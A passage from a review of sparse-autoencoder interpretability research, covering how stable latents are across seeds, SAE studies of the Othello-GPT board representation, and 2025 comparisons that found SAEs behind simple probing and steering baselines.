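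The team also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. A much smaller share of latents was stable across seeds, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one when description scores did not, which partly addresses the problem that Heap and colleagues raised. The measure is also less exposed to the artefact in Nanda's replication, because it compares decoder directions and the artefact affected the encoder.

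An unstable latent can still reflect something real. If a model uses a three-dimensional subspace of its activation space, one SAE might place latents along the three axes, while another places a latent along the diagonal between them. The diagonal has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each axis, so it fails the 0.7 test, even though both dictionaries can span the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable latents' subspace in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. They then built artificial data with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace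 is enough to produce unstable latents, but not that it explains all of those in GPT-2. Longer training didn't remove GPT-2's unstable latents, and their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The finding that stable latents matter most has an exception. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which put 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction with one aligned latent or, with the same loss, several tilted ones whose perpendicular components cancel. Each run learns a different set of tilted latents. Removing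 one of them disrupts the cancellation and worsens the model's predictions, so it ranks near the top.

In the affected models, Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards, and the shared fraction of the top 50 rose to between 73 and 99.5%. ReLU SAEs didn't have the problem, because tilted latents need larger activations, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The tilted latents are only about 1% of a dictionary, so the result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' random samples. But if a team publishes the most important latents of a TopK SAE, those may be the ones another team is least likely to find.

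Checking stability normally requires several training runs, but Lim and colleagues showed that six statistics from a single run can predict fairly well which latents will recur. The best predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

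### Penalising large weights

If the training objective leaves too much freedom, an extra term might remove some of it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty effectively acted only on the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

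The penalty also killed most of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 latents with k = 40. The count still rose along with the percentage, from about 330 latents (2% of the full dictionary) to roughly 600 (35% of 1,699). But Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from ending up with a dictionary of a suitable size, and they didn't test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents.

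They also tested whether the surviving latents were more useful for steering. A language model judged whether adding a latent's direction moved the text towards the concept in its description, and the success rate rose from 6.3% for the ordinary SAE to 13.0% for the penalised one. The comparison somewhat favours the penalised SAE, because only 185 of its 300 sampled latents received a valid description and entered the test, while all 300 from the ordinary SAE did.

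### Dictionaries from different language models

Two language models have separate activation spaces, so researchers cannot take the cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other. They usually compare when latents fire instead. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. In practice the two measures often agree, at least within one model. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with k = 64 or 128, the activity of latents with matching directions had a median correlation of 0.90.

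Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M in *Towards Universality*. Mamba is a language-model architecture that has no attention and carries information through the text in a running state. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained ReLU SAEs on every layer of both models and ran them on 1 million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent from any layer.

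The average of these highest correlations was 0.681. Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity gave an average below 0.196 in 99% of cases. Individual neurons averaged only 0.291, against a random baseline of 0.078. Comparisons that change less are more informative. Retraining only the SAE on the same Pythia model gave 0.806, and using a Pythia model trained with another seed gave 0.725. So retraining the SAE alone lowers the average by 0.194 from perfect agreement, changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more.

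This is good evidence that the choice between these two architectures makes little difference to which features SAEs find. It is weaker evidence that both models learned the same concepts, because a latent that fires on one word can have a close match in almost any model run on the same text. Wang and colleagues noticed that simple latents tend to have higher correlations than complex ones. Their random baseline corrects for searching through many latents, but it doesn't measure how much agreement the text alone would produce. Training SAEs on a Mamba with random weights would test that better.

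Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the latents of two models are arranged similarly, even if they point in different directions. They paired latents by correlated activity, then compared the geometry of the two sets of decoder directions with two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear combinations of the coordinates in each space that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages their correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between all pairs of latents within each dictionary and measures how similarly the two sets of distances are ranked.

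The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. The RSA score was only 0.195, though its random baseline was close to zero. The two sets of latents therefore have similar arrangements up to a linear transformation, but the distances between individual latents agree much less.

These scores come from a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs that shared no top token, and cases where several latents had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. Removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably, so 0.70 is not an estimate for the whole dictionary. The comparison also works only for models with the same tokenizer, and the closely related models in the study probably agree more than unrelated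 ones would.

### Two readings of the disagreement

Song and colleagues think researchers should treat inconsistency as a fault to fix and report PW-MCC alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Ablation and steering experiments target particular latents, and if those latents depend on the seed, the conclusions may too. Some fixes already exist. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept the ones that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE, which was more stable and had nearly the usual reconstruction quality. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that infers the active latents separately for each input, and this method recovered artificial features almost perfectly.

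Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one of several useful ways to divide up activation space. They see no reason to expect a single complete list of the features a model uses, and an SAE's categories can be divided further.

SAEs trained from different seeds can disagree even when there is a correct list of features to find. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, SAEs with 160 latents had to recover 80 true features. They matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature, and which ones did so varied between runs. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are right, either. PCA gives essentially the same directions every time on the same data, but Cunningham's team found those directions harder to interpret than SAE latents. Song and colleagues accept that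 a consistent dictionary can still give a wrong account of the model.

The evidence from GPT-2 fits a position between the two readings. The model and data largely determine about half of the latents, and for some of the rest, they determine only the subspace the latents span. Conclusions that don't depend on particular latents may therefore replicate better than the latents themselves. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found an average similarity of about 0.35 between SAEs with different seeds, but its measure of how localised the causal effects are was stable across separately trained networks. A team that cannot find a published latent should therefore check whether its own dictionary covers the same subspace before reporting a failed replication.

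## Several teams look for the board in a model that plays Othello

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so when two dictionaries differ, researchers can't tell which one has missed something. Board games partly solve this problem. If a model has to keep track of a board to predict the next move, researchers can list the features they expect, square by square, and count how many an SAE recovers. In early 2024 several people were doing this separately with a model that plays Othello. They first found that SAEs recover very little of the board, but their results agreed partly because of a choice they shared.

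### The board and the probes

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A written game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work through all the flips to know the colour of a disc after 30 moves.

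Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on such lists in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The model, which researchers call Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token per square, and never received the rules or a picture of the board. Even so, it predicts illegal moves only about 0.01% of the time. There are too many possible games to memorise, which suggests that the model works out the board internally.

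The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, according to a summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

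Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler representation of the board in the same model. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4. This also explains why earlier linear probes, trained to classify discs as black or white, had done badly. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A probe with a hidden layer can compute this either-or combination from the separate facts, but a linear probe can't.

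Other researchers soon confirmed the linear code on models they had trained themselves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Dean Hazineh, Zechen Zhang and Jeffery Chiu reported that linear probes work even on a single-layer model. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin got more than 97% accuracy in the later layers of another retrained model, and could flip a disc in its internal board by adding one direction at one layer. Both are replications in the strict sense. Nanda's result is slightly less independent, because his co-author Wattenberg also co-wrote the original paper.

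Later work has mostly supported the claim. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven families of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and argued that their method gives more direct evidence of an internal board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether a probe could score well without the model tracking any flips. Its baselines were summaries of the move list, the most detailed of which is equivalent to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The evidence for an internal board was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

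The training games matter, however. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of the model trained on championship games instead of random ones. That version could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board.

### Nine features out of 180

Robert Huben, who had compared the two SAE projects of 2023, wanted to know whether an SAE would find these directions without labels. He trained a model with the original architecture on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. It predicted illegal moves 5% of the time. He trained linear probes on layer 6, as Nanda had recommended, and they misclassified about 10% of squares. His model therefore represented the board, though less clearly than the original did.

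To compare probes with latents, Huben used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Suppose a latent is supposed to detect that a certain square is empty. Pick one random position x⁺ where the square is empty and one random position x⁻ where it isn't. If s is the latent's activity,

AUROC = P(s(x⁺) > s(x⁻))

with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The measure doesn't require a cutoff for when the latent counts as "on", and it doesn't depend on how common the property is.

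The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, which gives 192 features. Huben's probes scored above 0.9 on all of them except the 12 for the four central squares, which are never empty. That left 180 features that a linear direction could detect. He also used 0.9 as the threshold for latents, though he called it semi-arbitrary.

He trained the SAE on the residual stream after layer 6. It had 1,024 latents and tied weights, with about 122 latents active at a time, and its reconstruction missed 17% of the variance. The SAE did best on parts of the board state that don't require tracking flips. Only nine latents passed, and all nine detected whether a square was empty, which a model can compute from whether the square has appeared in the move list. The best latent for a disc's owner scored 0.86, and it tracked a corner, where discs can never flip. Away from the corners, the best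 score was 0.83.

Huben repeated the training with ten seeds, which also changed the order of the games. The good detectors kept appearing on the same squares, mainly the corners and the ring of 12 around the centre. Individual latents in language models often fail to recur across seeds, but Huben compared which squares had a detector, not the latents' directions. The low count wasn't the result of one unlucky run. Because all ten runs used the same model, layer and recipe, they can't show which of these was responsible.

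Many of the remaining latents may have represented something that wasn't on Huben's list. One responded when five consecutive squares on a line were all white, and more weakly when the five squares next to them were all white. He had no quick way to find such patterns, since Othello positions are much harder to read than text.

### Other teams had already looked

After Huben published his result, Andy Arditi commented that his group had trained SAEs on Li's original model, also at layer 6, with various dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, and had found "extremely similar" results. The group hadn't written them up, and Arditi added that "after seeing this post I don't think we have to". Huben suggested a "'diff' or comparison post, just listing where your methods and results were different", and mentioned that readers had liked his earlier comparison with Anthropic.

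Huben's model played much worse than the original, so its internal board might have been too poor for an SAE to find. Arditi's comment reported a similar result in the original model, and if that holds, poor play can't fully explain Huben's result. But the comment is hard to assess because it gave no count, pass mark or list of squares, although the group's code was public. Nanda also influenced both efforts. Arditi's group worked under him in a mentoring programme, and Huben had followed his advice in choosing layer 6.

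Another researcher, also training SAEs on the original model, reported that simple features such as "mine" or "empty" were indeed rare in the later layers but more common in the middle ones. Latents in the later layers tended to respond to combinations of neighbouring squares instead.

Huben then tried other layers, and layer 3 gave up to 30 latents above the pass mark. Other commenters suspected the tied weights, and untying them improved the results slightly more, mostly in layers 2 to 4. Huben revised his headline result from 9 of 180 features (5%) to 33 of 180 (18%). Most of the increase seems to have come from changing the layer. The two teams had therefore agreed on a very low count partly because of where they had both looked.

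Layer 6 had been a reasonable choice, because linear probes are very accurate there. But a probe measures whether the information is present, and the model may already have used it by then. When Baldwin overwrote the whole internal board with one from a different game, the model's predictions followed the new board best if the change came at layers 4 and 5, although probe accuracy peaked at layer 6. (Some authors number the layers from 0 and others from 1, so these figures can be off by one.)

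Singh and colleagues offer a likely reason why late latents respond to combinations. In the original model, layers 0 to 4 mainly compute the board state, while layers 5 and 6 compute which moves are legal. Whether a move is legal depends on several squares at once, such as an empty square with one of "theirs" next to it and one of "mine" beyond that. Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron in layer 5. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity.

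They also switched off the neurons that respond to one such pattern. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the probability of the corresponding move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons clearly contribute to those predictions, but the probability rarely fell that far, so the model must have other ways to make them.

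The trend with depth also appears in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA thesis that used a smaller 6 × 6 board and a different kind of SAE. A short decision tree described 35.8% of latents almost perfectly in layer 0, but only 6.8% in layer 5. The thesis counted how many latents have a simple description, whereas Huben counted how many listed features have a latent.

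The favoured squares also depend on the layer. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) retrained the model and trained SAEs with ten seeds. They tallied the squares that the best latents detected, using a much looser AUROC cutoff of 0.7. Corners and edges stood out in layer 1, while central squares became more prominent in layers 2 and 4. Du and colleagues took the recurring patterns as evidence that SAEs are robust, but their latents for whether a disc can still be flipped varied between seeds.

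The broader finding held when the layer changed. Even in Huben's revised count, 147 of the 180 features had no good detector. In his layer 3 run, only one detector was for a square in the ring between the inner 4 × 4 area and the edge of the board.

### Finding every type and finding every square

A month before Huben's report, a team at Fudan University published what looks like the opposite result. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) wrote that their dictionaries found all the types of features that earlier probes had found. They gave examples of latents for the latest move, a square holding the player's own disc, an empty square and a legal move.

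The two results are compatible. He's team needed only one latent for one square to establish that a type exists, whereas Huben needed a separate detector for every square and state. He's team did not report how many squares had one. They interpreted each latent from the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, where it was most active. If a square holds the player's own disc in nearly all of those positions, the label looks right, even if the latent is inactive in many other positions where the square also holds the player's disc. Such a latent could fail Huben's test.

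The set-ups differed too. He and colleagues trained a smaller model, with six layers and 128 dimensions, that still predicted legal moves 99.5% of the time. They used untied weights and trained SAEs on the output of each attention and MLP layer instead of the residual stream. Their board latents came mainly from the middle of the network, as in Huben's later runs. About 75% of the latents in each dictionary were dead, which the team blamed on a sparsity penalty that was probably too weak. With so many differences, the comparison can't show whether any one of them made board features easier to find.

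Later in 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), turned the question into two standard measures. They trained more than 500 SAEs on layer 6 of Li's original model and released them. Both measures use the F1 score, which combines precision P (how often the property holds when the latent fires) with recall R (how often the latent fires when the property holds):

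F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single latent for each board property. Board reconstruction combines latents. The team labelled each latent with every property that held at least 95% of the time when the latent fired, then used the labels of all active latents to rebuild the board in new games.

The measures can diverge if, for example, one latent fires when e3 and e4 both hold the player's discs, and another fires when e3 does but e4 doesn't. If the two cases are equally common, each latent has perfect precision for "e3 is mine" but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. Together, the two latents identify the player's disc on e3 every time. A commenter on Huben's post had predicted this kind of latent, because the sparsity penalty favours one latent for a combination over several for its parts.

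The best scores for each method fit that prediction:

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At the layer where Arditi's group had found few simple board features, SAE latents together contained nearly all of the board. The random-weights row is a control, included because SAEs on random language models can also get good interpretability scores. The SAE on the random Othello model could reconstruct almost nothing, so the 0.95 must come mostly from what the trained model learned.

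The commenter also argued that researchers "don't get to pick the ontology", meaning that an SAE may divide the board into units other than single squares without being wrong. Huben accepted this but thought it was a problem, because if a model contains a description that people understand and the SAE produces a different one, someone searching for a particular concept could miss it. Karvonen's results support both points. The SAE's features contained the board information, but the team needed labelled boards to reconstruct it, and nobody has such labels for most concepts in a language model.

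Coverage also can't be converted into Huben's count. A latent with an AUROC of about 0.9 might fire on 80% of the positions where a property holds and 15% of the others. Its F1 score would be 0.71 if the property held in a quarter of all positions, but 0.51 if it held in a tenth. Karvonen's SAEs were also larger, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, and were trained on 300 million tokens, while Huben's were trained on about 21 million activations, counting repeats. Larger dictionaries scored higher on both measures, so size and training may have limited Huben's count as well.

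### Shared tools in the later studies

Two years later, Cao and colleagues used the same evaluation code and found that its coverage score leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by 192, so no SAE can score above 128/192, or 0.667. Their own scores peaked near 0.5, close to the published 0.52. If the published score used the same divisor, the corrected value is 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above the 0.667 maximum, so it must have been calculated differently, and the gap between SAEs and probes may be smaller than it appears. Single latents at layer 6 may also be better detectors than the early reports suggested. Applying Huben's AUROC test to the released SAEs would check this.

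Cao and colleagues also compared eight kinds of SAE at layer 5, choosing versions with roughly the same number of active latents. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so a team that tried only one kind could conclude either that SAEs recover most of the board or that they recover less than half of it. Five of the eight SAEs came from Karvonen's release, so the study partly remeasures existing SAEs.

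The public file of games that Cao and colleagues used to test the model is in alphabetical order and stops at 45 MB, which cuts one opening short. By symmetry, each of the four possible first moves should begin 25% of the games, but one of them begins only 11%. The loading code also shuffles within a window of 10,000 games, so a different seed still draws games from the same small part of the file. Cao and colleagues therefore don't count a run with a different seed as a replication. Two teams that used this file to map which squares an SAE detects best could find the same lopsided pattern even if the model treated all four sides of the board alike.

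## Three studies find sparse autoencoders behind simpler baselines, 2025

Language models have no known answer to check an SAE against, as the board provides in Othello. Three studies in early 2025 therefore tested SAEs on practical tasks that simpler methods can also do. In each study, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, and SAEs did worse than the best simple method. The studies overlap, though, because two share authors and all three used SAEs from the same public collection.

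### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They tested two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of these SAEs' latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and ordinary answers from Gemma served as texts without it. The supervised methods could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept.

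One of the simplest methods is the difference of means:

w = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

This w serves as the steering vector, and its dot product with a new activation gives the detection score.

For steering, the model answered ten instructions per concept. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

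3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, but a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept gets nothing. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
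| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction per concept for both tasks.

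Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from the descriptions of its latents. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best separated text with the concept from text without it, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still below the difference of means, and barely above the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words. The same change did not improve steering. The linear probe is a clearer example of how a direction that detects a concept well can be poor for steering, since it was among the best methods for detection and steered worse than the SAE.

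### Two studies of probing

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested only detection, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They read the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

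For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Choosing this way kept them from picking winners after seeing the test results. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and the difference measures how much adding SAE probes helps. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

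SAE probes gave no gain on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. The team had expected SAEs to help most when data are poor, because a few meaningful latents should leave less room for overfitting. The probes also failed to beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In one such case, a latent detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

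These results conflict with a 2024 report from Anthropic, in which SAE probes slightly beat the baselines on one dataset. Anthropic had taken each latent's maximum over all tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they then let the baseline learn how much weight to give each token when combining them, the share fell to 8.7%. They couldn't check the original dataset, so SAEs may still have an advantage there. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described its results as "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months before.

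Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one safety task, detecting whether a user of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B intends harm. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks (added text meant to get a model to comply). They then tested the probes on requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on these new requests. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAE also seems to discard information that matters for generalisation. Training a linear probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction instead of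 the raw activations lowered AUROC by 0.048 on the new requests, but by only 0.002 on test requests similar to the training data.

The DeepMind team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority for the time being. It said its own probing results would not have been enough for this decision, and it cited similar problems found by Wu, Kantamneni and others. The decision is therefore partly based on the other two studies and should not count as separate evidence.

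### Shared authors and shared autoencoders

| | Wu and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-9B |
| Layers of the 9B model | 20 and 31 | 20 | 20 |
| SAEs | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope; Llama Scope for a repeat | Gemma Scope, original and retrained |
| Labelled data | Mostly written by GPT-4o-mini | 113 datasets from varied sources | Harmful and harmless requests |
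| Neel Nanda | Thanked for advice on choosing latents | Senior author | Author |
| Senthooran Rajamanoharan | No role stated | Author and adviser | Joint first author |

The two probing studies have two authors in common, so their agreement is only partly independent. Wu's team shares no authors with either study. Its only visible link to them is Nanda's advice on how to choose latents, which should have helped the SAEs if it had any effect.

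Seven of the eight people who wrote the DeepMind post had also built Gemma Scope. This reduces the post's independence, but it also makes bias against SAEs less likely, because they had put years of work into them.

The shared SAEs are a bigger problem. All three studies tested layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, in its original or instruction-tuned version, using SAEs from one collection that all started from the same seed. A flaw specific to these SAEs would have affected all three studies. Only Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this, by repeating their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, which a different team had trained.

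They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that Karvonen's team had trained for SAEBench, a set of standard tests. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. The newest, the Matryoshka SAE, learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. Smith and colleagues considered it a hopeful sign because it reduces absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate when a more specific latent does.

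Because the three studies used different tasks and labels, their agreement is good evidence that Gemma Scope latents add little when labelled examples are available. The evidence that this is true of sparse autoencoders in general comes mostly from one team's checks.

### Steering with better-chosen latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Neuronpedia's descriptions are based on the texts that activate a latent, which may be a poor guide to how the latent affects the output. One early-layer latent activates on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A later-layer latent whose direction favours the word "hair" steered the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

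They proposed an output score to find latents of the second kind. First they project the latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. Then they amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

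(1 − r/V) p

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. A high score means that the latent really promotes the tokens its direction points to. High scores occurred mainly in the last third of the layers.

Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, with and without a filter on this score.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
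| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the two- to threefold improvement they report appeared before any filtering. At layer 31, the unfiltered SAE score was already almost three times the published one, which they attribute to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The filter itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. It also removed concepts whose latents scored too low, while the averages for the other methods include every concept. The rerun therefore shows that SAE steering can come close to fine-tuning when a suitable latent exists, but it doesn't measure how often one exists. Prompting still scored about twice as high.

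A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed more of the poor performance to the latents' descriptions. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but again below prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. They also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and the scores were largely consistent with the low ones Wu and colleagues reported, so a second team has now reproduced this part of AxBench.

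The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that a latent already matched well, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts and from different layers. Their method also needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports difficulty in choosing latents. The latents most strongly associated statistically with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resemble that of a trained probe tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that a concept can be split among several latents.

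Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to replicate Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet with open SAEs for Llama 3.1. They extracted interpretable latents and steered the model with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. This sensitivity may help explain why two teams got 0.140 and 0.387 on the same benchmark.

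### Known and unknown concepts

In AxBench and the two probing studies, the researcher names a concept, and the method has to detect it or make the model express it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts the researcher has not named. For example, a researcher with no candidate answer might want to know what makes readers click on a headline. An SAE trained on representations of the headlines provides a list of latents, and the researcher can look for those that predict clicks and then read their descriptions. The answer may be a familiar idea, such as surprise, and is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have named it beforehand.

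This explains much of the pattern in the results. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do, and a probe with good labels can use that information directly. But someone has to choose the concept before training a probe. Peng and colleagues cite two successes in finding unknown concepts: generating hypotheses about text data, and Anthropic's work on how a model plans a poem or adds numbers. Movva led the first of these projects, so the case for SAEs also relies partly on its proponents' own work.

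The probing studies also provide some evidence about using SAEs for discovery. Smith and colleagues found a latent that fires on question marks, which led them to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the dataset before comparing methods, so their linear probe also benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that did not match many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression had also flagged many of the bad labels, and in another dataset it could reveal the same accidental punctuation cue as the SAE. Discovery needs baselines as much as detection does, and so far few studies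 have provided them.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks commented on the DeepMind post, questioning what the probing experiments measure. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that depends on a few clear concepts need not beat one that uses all the activations. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a large gap still counts against SAEs. The team acknowledged in the post that it had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should do better.

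Marks also described a case that falls between known and unknown concepts. Someone may know that a classifier relies on gender but have no data that separate gender from the property the classifier should use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed such a bias by switching off the latents that people judged to be about gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that the SAE method would work on harder ones.

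## Five organisations rebuild Anthropic's circuit tracing

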